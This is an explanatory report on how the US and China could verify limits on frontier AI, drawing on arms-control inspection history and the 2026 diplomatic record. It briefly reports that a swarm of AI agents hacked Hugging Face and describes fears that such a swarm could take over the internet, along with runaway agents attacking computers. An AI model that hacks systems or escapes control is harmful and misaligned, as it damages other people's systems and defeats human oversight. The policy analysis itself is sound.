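# Verification of frontier AI that both the United States and China could accept

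## What would the United States and China need to check, and what have they agreed so far?

The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models. Both governments acknowledge that AI poses risks to them both, and in 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue about those risks. A more ambitious idea than dialogue is that the two states might limit what they do with frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building them. Such a limit needs verification, which means that one party checks whether another is keeping an agreed rule. Many of the methods of verification, and most of its vocabulary, come from arms control.

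Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations without notifying the other. Each would probably start with a declaration, a formal statement about its own facilities, equipment or activities that others can then check. Here it would list large data centres and the chips in each. An on-site inspection is a visit to a facility by foreign or international inspectors, such as a yearly count of the chips at a declared data centre in Virginia or Guizhou. If American officials suspected that China had left a data centre off its list, they could demand a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of a violation. Managed access means rules that let the inspected party hide what is secret while still showing inspectors what they need. For example, the hosts might switch off the screens and cover the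 cabling, but let the visitors count the chips. All of these measures require the host's cooperation, unlike national technical means, which are a state's own ways of watching another from outside, such as a satellite that photographs the cooling plant of a new building.

Inspectors could use a count of chips to estimate how quickly a data centre's operators could break the rule, but not to determine whether they had. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit for comparing others, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. A data centre with 100,000 of them, running at 40 per cent of that speed, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The count would be the same if the chips had spent that month answering customers' questions.

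A state might therefore face requests to open its sites, its computing records and its models. Inspectors could learn from the sites how much computing power is present, and from the records, which log which jobs ran on which chips and for how long, what the operators did with it. They would need to examine the models if a rule concerned abilities or behaviour, such as a promise not to release a system that gives working help with biological weapons, because counting chips cannot verify such a promise. Opening models also exposes more than opening sites. A visitor to a data hall may learn something about its layout, but anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the model itself. What the two states need to check depends on what they promise, and promises about behaviour require some of the most intrusive checks.

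### Why a bare promise is worth little

The US and Chinese governments each treat the lead in AI as a matter of security. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, as Lim and Kok (2026) note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. If the two governments promised restraint with no way to check it, one that kept its promise while the other cheated would fall behind. The cheating would also be hard to see, because it would happen inside buildings that may look much the same from outside whatever the chips are doing. Each government can work this out and knows that the other can, so even one that would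 rather keep its promise has a reason to break it first.

This reasoning applies only to promises that a state would gain by breaking. Both sides want early warning that a runaway AI system is attacking computers in both countries, so they can exchange such warnings without much checking. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, made a similar point to Lim and Kok about the alert system that Washington proposed in September, saying that it acknowledges shared vulnerabilities and does not require strategic trust first. Most of what the two governments agreed in 2026 also needs little checking.

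The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a common model for checking promises of restraint. Since 1957 it has promoted civil nuclear technology and checked that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare their material, inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on site, and the agency's board can report a state in breach to the United Nations Security Council. A similar agency for AI would collect declarations of chips and data centres, send inspectors and report violations. American and Chinese officials would then not have to inspect each other directly, though people disagree about whether the two states should agree on the checks before they set up the agency. The nuclear approach only partly fits AI, because inspectors can discover that uranium is missing by weighing what remains, but a copied AI model leaves the original in place.

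### The diplomatic record

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, to set up a channel for reporting incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these steps involves verification. The published wording does not require either state to declare a facility, admit an inspector or show the other a computing record or a model.

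The two governments had already held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, again with no means of checking. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies on both sides, attributes this to the dialogue being run by generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials, without institutions that had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

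Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome. Asia Society later observed that the United States had issued no parallel statement, and Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it.

People inside the industry pressed for something stronger. In July 2026 AI workers petitioned for tools to control the pace of development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. By pacing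 he meant giving developers time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training and technical progress continued.

His plan has three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators lasting access inside the firm, which Anthropic undertook to do at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
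3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. But they would check a company that had let them in, which is very different from one state checking another. He warns about "the challenges of verifying compliance" when he describes the step that would bring in China.

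Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered two days later. He warned that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and called on all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development", as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports. The reported remarks don't mention checks, which is unsurprising because a government that rejects a slowdown has little reason to discuss how to verify one.

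Trump objected to the proposal too. He dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, while Chinese state-backed media saw the proposal as a tactic to give the United States the advantage.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads on trade, in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". They had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He also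 wanted protocols for reaching a common understanding of the main risks, including out-of-control agents and non-state actors in cyberspace, according to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

Trade officials are an odd choice for talks meant to lead to verification. Asia Society points out that the US Treasury has not traditionally been a major player in AI policy and that Bessent's staff is small. Most of the government's expertise in testing frontier models is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no power over whether a company releases a model. According to the same analysis, China still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and says it hinders the talks separately from mistrust. The gap would hinder verification even more, because a government that has not decided who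 tests its own companies' models will struggle to test a rival's models or answer a rival's questions about its own.

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, turned the talks into published commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the relevant passages from both governments' texts, which are nearly identical in wording. Both set up a dialogue on the technology's dangers and benefits, and both provide for a bilateral channel to communicate about incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and refers to "SI incidents", while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and refers to "AI incidents". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

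"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. In technical writing, superintelligence usually means a system far beyond human ability. Readers who assume that meaning will misread the White House text, because the dialogue also covers ordinary AI. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout. The mismatch probably does no harm while the two governments are only exchanging views. It could do considerable harm in an agreement with declarations and inspections, because both parties would have to mean the same systems by the same words.

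The incident channel is the more concrete of the two results, but Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Like a declaration, an alert relies on a state to report on itself. The published terms give the receiving state no right to check the report and no way to find out about an incident that the other side did not disclose.

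A simpler worry is that nobody will answer. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told them that the mechanism could build confidence and was easily achievable, but that it was unclear whether the two sides would use it effectively. He expected it to do little to reduce the competition.

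### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent predicted that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange is the agenda item closest to verification, because any later agreement to test models would need methods that both states accept. But it would not give either state access to the other's models.

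Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the meeting that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The Chinese account, a Xinhua report that Xiong (2026) reproduces in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, says that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it records no agreement on military use.

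Neither side has explained how the military pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The pledge would be among the hardest promises to check from outside, because a strike can look exactly the same whether or not an officer approved it.

The meeting also made no progress toward an international agency. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI.

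It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round or, if it did, what the round produced. EconoTimes described the talks as still due on 17 November. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks after the trip covers the leaders' agreement but mentions no session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still had a caption saying the next round was set for November. Perhaps officials counted the leaders' meeting as the round, met without announcing it, or delayed the round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

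## How has China responded when foreigners asked to inspect?

China had received 710 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention alone by March 2025, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). American officials have also visited Chinese companies to check what happened to American exports, and American inspectors have read the working papers of the accountants who audit Chinese firms. None of the commitments of 2026 would bring a foreign inspector into China, and people who doubt that stricter ones are possible often argue, wrongly, that China refuses all on-site inspection. But China has fought hard over who may demand an inspection and on what evidence, it blocked one kind of American visit for more than two years, and it keeps its nuclear weapons programme closed to inspectors.

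### The search of the Yinhe

In late July 1993, American intelligence agencies came to believe that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. These chemicals can be used to make mustard gas and nerve gas. The ship was to sail from Shanghai to the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, stopping at Hong Kong, Jakarta and Dammam in Saudi Arabia. John Tkacik, once the State Department's lead China analyst, later described the intelligence in an oral history excerpted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018).

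Secretary of State Warren Christopher said the United States had "reliable information" and was "determined to inspect the ship", according to The Independent's *US cargo threat*. American planes and warships followed the Yinhe around the Persian Gulf for nearly a month, while diplomats tried to persuade Gulf states to let it dock for a search. China denied the charge, and President Jiang Zemin assured visiting members of Congress that the ship was not carrying the alleged chemicals. China also called the United States a self-appointed international policeman, but it did not refuse a search. The Independent reported that China had offered to have the cargo checked at Dubai.

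Saudi officials led the search at Dammam, with Chinese officials taking part and American experts assisting. When China announced the result, it was unclear whether the inspectors had looked into all 600 containers or only the two dozen or so bound for Iran (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The State Department then acknowledged that an inspection of the ship's 600 containers "revealed no evidence of these chemicals", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. The department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" and cited the dangers of proliferation. China wanted a public apology and compensation for its losses, as the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reports.

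The search cleared China in a way that its own denials could not, and a refusal would have left the accusation standing. An arms-control specialist might therefore see the affair as a success for inspection, but Chinese officials concluded that Washington would stop a ship on secret evidence and face no penalty for being wrong. The official magazine Outlook wrote that the affair was not an isolated incident, according to the South China Morning Post's *Washington told to learn from Yinhe*. Within months Chinese diplomats were negotiating a treaty that raised the more general question of whether one state's intelligence should be enough to send inspectors into another.

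### The test-ban talks, 1994 to 1996

The possible abuse of on-site inspections was one of the two issues on which China held out longest when negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. A worldwide network of stations monitors for explosions with seismometers, underwater microphones and detectors of radioactive particles. If a signal is ambiguous, inspectors can go to the place and look for traces such as radioactive gas or a collapsed cavity. The negotiations, held at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, were the first important multilateral disarmament talks in which China took part from beginning to end, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary from CISAC, Stanford University's arms-control centre.

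*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. The United States wanted a state to be able to request an inspection on any evidence, including what it had gathered by its own national technical means. American negotiators pointed to Iraq, whose nuclear programme had escaped the IAEA's inspectors until 1991. China wanted inspections to rest only on data from the shared network. Its delegation described national technical means as "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and its ambassador, Sha Zukang, spoke of "a self-assumed mandate as a 'world police'". China and Pakistan both said that false American intelligence had already harmed them. Many developing countries sympathised with China's position because only a few rich states owned such means and could choose when to use them.

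Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, proposed a compromise that let a state support its inspection request with evidence from national technical means if it had used them in a way "consistent with generally recognised principles of international law". The negotiators understood this wording to rule out espionage. China had declared that it would not accept inspections triggered by evidence from national technical means, but it eventually accepted them.

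Negotiators fought harder over the vote needed to launch an inspection, which a council of 51 member states would decide. Under a "red light" rule, a requested inspection would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it, while under a "green light" rule it would go ahead only if the council voted in favour. Ramaker proposed a green light by simple majority, or 26 votes, which the Americans were willing to accept. Sha called the question "make or break" and said that China could not sign unless the threshold was two-thirds, or 34 votes. As late as June 1996, the Canadian diplomat who moderated the talks on inspections complained to the Conference on Disarmament that many delegations were "digging deeper trenches".

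Sha then insisted on dealing directly with the Americans and lowered his demand to three-fifths. They settled on 30 votes instead of 26, the only substantive change to Ramaker's final text. The four extra votes mattered because China had said it feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it. North America and Western Europe hold 10 of the council's seats and Eastern Europe holds seven. If all 17 voted together, they would need the support of 13 states from Africa, Asia and Latin America, rather than nine.

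China got other protections too. Inspected states may use managed access, and the council can penalise a state for a "frivolous or abusive" request, for example by making it pay the costs. China mostly failed to get the slower timetable it wanted. It had proposed up to three days of compulsory consultation, followed by up to three weeks of consideration and preparation, by which time short-lived traces might have disappeared. The final text gives inspectors a week to reach the site.

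India, Israel and Pakistan also wanted inspections to be a rare last resort, and Israel's position on several points was closer to China's than to America's. A few years earlier, the United States had backed away from "anytime, anywhere" inspections when its own sites would have been subject to them.

China signed the treaty in September 1996, judging the text to be the best result it could get, according to CISAC. But the treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has used the 30-vote procedure, and China's commitment to accept it is untested. China does allow monitoring. The test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, announced that its head had toured China's national data centre and several of the monitoring stations on Chinese territory. The United States has accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test. China's ambassador in Geneva called the charge "completely unfounded" and a pretext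 for new American tests, according to Newsday. An inspection might settle the dispute, but neither state can demand one because the treaty is not in force.

### Routine inspection of chemical plants

China's longest experience with foreign inspectors has been under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in April 1997. Member states declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends its own international staff to check them.

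By April 2023, China had received 621 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). Of these, 475 were of industry, and the other 146 concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces buried or abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War. China has the world's largest chemical industry and the most declared facilities. The report lists 1,450 plant sites that China declared in 2023. Of these, 1,390 were large enough to qualify for inspection, about 28 per cent of all such facilities in the world.

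Inspections have since continued at a similar pace. According to the *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation* (2025) to the OPCW, China received 33 industry inspections a year for three years running, and more than 500 in total, "without a single issue requiring further attention". This is China's own assessment, but its delegation presented it to a meeting of the other member states, whose organisation employs the inspectors and could have contradicted it.

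China has let the OPCW into even a military laboratory, for a technical visit in June 2019. The laboratory belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences. The convention allows each state one small facility of this kind for work with the most dangerous chemicals, and this is China's.

At 33 inspections a year, the average Chinese site would see an inspector only about once in 42 years, though inspectors visit the riskier plants more often. The two categories in the 2023 report, industry and Japanese weapons, account for all 621 inspections, so none was a challenge inspection. Every industrial site inspected was one that China itself had declared. The record is therefore good evidence that China will let international staff into declared sites, year after year and in large numbers, but it is of little help in predicting how China would respond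 if another state named a site that China had not declared.

China gains a good deal from this arrangement. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with states outside it, so being outside it would be costly for China, which has the world's largest chemical industry. The inspections also keep up the pressure on Japan, which has missed four deadlines for destroying the abandoned weapons. In 2025 China's delegation asked for more inspection of that work, calling on the OPCW to "reinforce its monitoring and verification efforts".

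China's support for inspection has not extended to letting inspectors assign blame. In June 2018 it and 23 other states voted against a decision that led the OPCW to set up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It then voted against the organisation's budget for five years in a row because the budget paid for that work. It argues that the convention gives the OPCW no such mandate and that some states exploit the issue for political ends. An international agency for AI would face the same objection if its staff went beyond checking declarations and named violators.

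### Nuclear safeguards

China's arrangement with the IAEA is narrower. In September 1985, China told the agency that it would open some of its civilian nuclear installations to safeguards, the agency's checks on nuclear material. The two signed an agreement in September 1988 that took effect a year later, according to the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988* (1989). China had admitted inspectors before March 1992, when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is the usual reason countries admit them.

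Even after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China had no duty to accept inspections, because it is one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises. Members outside these five must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material to show that none of it is going into bombs. Each of the five instead volunteers a list of civilian facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA picks a few to inspect, partly to gain experience with new methods and equipment. China's weapons programme is excluded, so these inspections cannot show that China is not making nuclear weapons, and they were not designed to.

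The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. Under the full version, a state tells the agency about much more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit places it hasn't declared. China signed its own version in December 1998 and brought it into force in March 2002, according to a treaty list from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010) notes that China was the first nuclear-weapon state to complete the legal steps.

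China could have refused in either case without legal penalty. By accepting, it gained standing as a responsible nuclear power, and probably some trade. Its 1985 offer came two months after President Reagan sent Congress an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation with China. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, a doctoral thesis on the period from 1980 to 2001, finds that China kept its non-proliferation pledges better when its relations with Washington were better. American policies that Beijing saw as a threat to its core security, such as missile defence, pushed it away from arms control. If that pattern still holds, a dispute unrelated to AI could weaken an agreement on AI inspections.

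### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

The inspectors from the international bodies in The Hague and Vienna work for organizations in which China has a vote. In the two commercial cases, the inspectors were American officials who applied American law and were prepared to impose a penalty.

Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must submit to inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator. For years, Chinese regulators restricted these inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove a company from American markets if the PCAOB could not properly inspect its auditor for three consecutive years (Jones Day, *U.S. and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials*, 2022).

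On 26 August 2022, with that clock running, the PCAOB signed an agreement with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and the Chinese finance ministry. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) describes it as the most detailed and prescriptive agreement the board had ever reached with China. According to the law firm Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*, it went further than the board's arrangements with any other foreign jurisdiction. The terms were:

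1. The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
2. Its inspectors see complete working papers, with nothing blacked out, and may keep what they need.
3. They may interview and take testimony from anyone who worked on the audits.

In a statement, PCAOB chair Erica Williams called the signed agreement a first step that her staff would now have to test (PCAOB 2022). More than 30 staff members went to Hong Kong to test it, according to a later PCAOB *Fact Sheet*, and their work ran from September to November (Vedder Price, *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report*). In December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time, and the threat of delisting receded.

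In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined at KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. Later that year it fined three firms from the mainland and Hong Kong a combined $7.9 million. Beijing did not cut off access after these embarrassing results, but the threat of a trading ban also remained. The board can issue a new finding whenever it is denied access, and in December 2022 Congress shortened the period before a ban from three years to two.

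On paper, China withheld nothing. But two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Neither government presented the departures as part of the agreement, but they put later audits of some of China's most sensitive companies out of the PCAOB's reach. A state can more easily agree to broad inspections if it can first remove what it most wants to protect.

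### Visits to the buyers of American goods

When an American company exports a sensitive product, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may send an officer to check that the buyer exists and is using the product as promised. In China, the commerce ministry must arrange the visit, and it can decline. The ministry is often involved before the goods leave America too, because some export licences require it to provide a statement about the end user, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*.

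The Chinese government allowed no end-use checks for more than two years before October 2022, an official of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recalled in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The bureau's main response was its Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose reliability it could not confirm and makes exporting to them more cumbersome. BIS's *Commerce Adds 33 Parties in the People's Republic of China* (2022) announced that 33 Chinese parties had been put on the list in February 2022, but the checks did not resume.

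On 7 October 2022 BIS adopted a stricter policy on blocked checks. If a host government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days BIS could put it on the Entity List, which cuts a company off from many American goods unless the exporter obtains a licence. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period began on 7 October, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. BIS also added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022).

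By the next month, Chinese companies were contacting American officials in Beijing to ask for checks, and a BIS officer was expected in Wuhan, home to some of China's leading chip makers, according to Che's *Tweak to US export control rules forces Chinese entities to cooperate*. On 6 December, the day the 60 days ran out, the senior BIS official Alan Estevez said that the Chinese ministry had become "more forthcoming". He was wary because he had seen such changes of attitude before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). This change lasted at least a year, during which BIS completed more than 130 checks in China. BIS rewarded the cooperation by taking 26 Chinese companies off the Unverified List in December 2022. It removed another 27 in August 2023, according to its *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023).

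BIS applied the same policy to Russia at the same time, but no successful checks followed there, and the bureau moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*. Sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had already cut Russia off from most American technology, so it had little left to lose by refusing, while Chinese companies still had a great deal to lose.

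But admitting inspectors did not protect companies from other restrictions. On the day BIS cleared the 26 Chinese companies, it put 36 others, including YMTC, on the Entity List for reasons unrelated to end-use checks. Chinese officials therefore have reason to question how much a company gains by allowing inspections.

### Does openness cost the weaker side more?

Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that transparency puts weak states at more risk than strong ones. The argument is clearest for nuclear weapons. Suppose one state has 1,000 warheads and another has 50, and each lets inspectors learn where 90% of them are. The stronger state still has 100 warheads that an attacker could not find, but the weaker one has only five, which may be too few to deter anyone. On this view, a state with a small arsenal and a policy of never striking first relies on secrecy to deter an attack,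 while its rival can rely on the size of its arsenal.

Some Western analysts accept much of this. In November 2025, China published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years, which disappointed readers who had hoped for details of the arsenal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* argues that such openness would not necessarily have been a good sign, because it could have meant that China was moving away from its defensive posture.

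Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* points out that Beijing avoids commitments on transparency and numerical limits while it tries to shape the rules for newer fields, including AI. The Union of Concerned Scientists reads the white paper as a tacit admission that China is substantially expanding its arsenal, and China cannot keep citing a small force as a reason for secrecy while it builds a larger one. Its complaint that only a few states own national technical means is also weaker than it was in 1996, because China now has a large fleet of reconnaissance satellites. Secrecy harms the weaker side too, since a rival that cannot count its weapons tends to assume the worst and build accordingly.

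China has let chemical inspectors in hundreds of times, but it leads the world in chemicals and has no declared weapons of its own to hide. I think this record shows that China resists inspection most where it is behind and where the other side's ignorance protects it. AI chips fit that description well. An honest count of China's chips would show American officials how well their export controls were working and where to tighten them, whereas a count of American chips would give Beijing much less to act on.

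### When China has said yes

In the two commercial cases, China agreed to inspections after years of refusing, once the penalties for refusing had increased. Each penalty was specific, had a set date, and fell on companies that Beijing wanted to keep in business abroad. A company whose inspection went well kept its listing or was removed from the blacklist.

China has sometimes accepted inspections without being threatened. It chose to join agreements that required chemical inspections and nuclear safeguards, under which international staff did the inspecting and started from China's own declarations. It saw a benefit in each, whether trade, standing or pressure on Japan. In the test-ban talks, it accepted the principle of a challenge inspection on Chinese soil once a rival could no longer launch one without the support of many other countries.

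In almost every case, China has kept what it most wanted to protect outside the inspectors' reach. Its nuclear weapons programme is not covered by its safeguards agreement, the state-owned companies left the New York Stock Exchange, and the commerce ministry decides when an American officer may visit a factory. It also helped that Saudi officials led the search of the Yinhe in a Saudi port and that the PCAOB's staff worked in Hong Kong.

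For AI, the obvious source of leverage is access to American chips, and Washington has been using it up. It did not tie its new chip restrictions of November 2026 to any inspection that China could have accepted to avoid them. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also look to past cooperation for guidance. They are cautious about how far it can guide AI verification, and say that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and work with the authorities and industry in each country.

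None of these episodes included the hardest case, in which foreign inspectors enter a site that China has neither declared nor agreed to open, at the demand of a rival that suspects it of cheating. The test-ban treaty has a procedure for such inspections, which requires 30 of 51 votes, but it cannot be used until the treaty, which dates from 1996, enters into force.

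## What has the United States let foreign inspectors see, and what has it held back?

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after more than six years of negotiation. American officials argued that visits would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets while doing little to catch cheats. The American drug industry had lobbied against routine visits to its sites, although the chemical industry had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention a few years earlier. Much of a drug company's value lies in knowledge that a visitor might carry away, and the same is true of AI companies.

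### The exceptions in American law

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction of its declared chemical weapons until the work ended in 2023. But the law Congress passed to put the treaty into effect, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, allows the president to refuse an inspection of any facility in the country after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".

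The convention has no such exception. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The test-ban negotiators considered this kind of "red light" rule and dropped it. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no president had to choose between the treaty and the American law.

Under the same law, samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not leave the country for analysis. The OPCW normally has laboratories in different countries analyse its samples, so that nobody has to rely on the host for the result. Supporters of the convention feared that other countries would copy these provisions and weaken the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). They had hoped to revise the provisions in the final negotiations between the House and the Senate,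 but Congress included the bill in a large spending act without amending it.

An American company can also withhold consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, the judge has to issue one promptly if the government swears that the treaty covers the site and that the OPCW selected it properly. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A company that refuses entry after a warrant is issued commits an offence.

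If an AI treaty followed this model, Chinese officials who suspected a secret training run in Texas would need evidence strong enough to satisfy an American judge. Much of it would probably come from their own intelligence services, which would be reluctant to hand it over.

The law also limits inspectors to records, processes and equipment that bear on compliance. They may not examine research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it. At a chemical plant, they can still inspect the tanks, pipes and shipping records. At an AI company, much of the evidence of how a model was trained would be research data, so negotiators would have to write any access to it into the treaty.

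Washington can object to individual inspectors too. In deciding whether to object, the president must give great weight to a reasonable belief that an inspector would endanger national security or the country's "economic well-being", according to the text on govinfo, the US government's online document archive. No court can review the objection. A president could easily apply these grounds to a Chinese AI specialist.

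The United States made a similar exception to what nuclear inspectors can see. Like China, it volunteered for the IAEA's Additional Protocol, signing it in 1998 and bringing it into force in 2009. The American version covers more than the Chinese one, which mainly concerns nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons. But the American version's first article excludes access to activities that the American government decides have "direct national security significance to the United States", and to any associated places or information.

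This exclusion leaves much of the civil nuclear power industry open to inspection, because reactors that generate electricity are mostly separate from the weapons complex. Frontier AI has no such separation. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) points out that companies such as Anthropic are central to the US government's adoption of advanced AI. If the military uses the same models as everyone else, a clause with this wording could exempt almost every leading American developer. China could claim the same exemption for its own companies.

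### Soviet inspectors in Utah

During the Cold War, the United States accepted much closer scrutiny from its main rival. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, it and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty let the Soviet Union station up to 30 inspectors at a plant in Magna, Utah, where the private company Hercules had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored the plant from 1988 to 2001. START I, a treaty the two states signed in 1991, allowed similar monitoring at a plant in Promontory, Utah, owned by another private company, Thiokol.

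The inspectors at Magna worked at the plant's gate and around its perimeter. They could check any departing vehicle large enough to hold a stage of a banned missile. They could not tour the workshops, where Hercules kept making motors for missiles the treaty allowed.

Washington accepted this arrangement because it wanted the same access to a Soviet plant at Votkinsk. The plant assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors needed to see what left the factory, and Washington could not have placed them there without letting Soviet inspectors into Utah.

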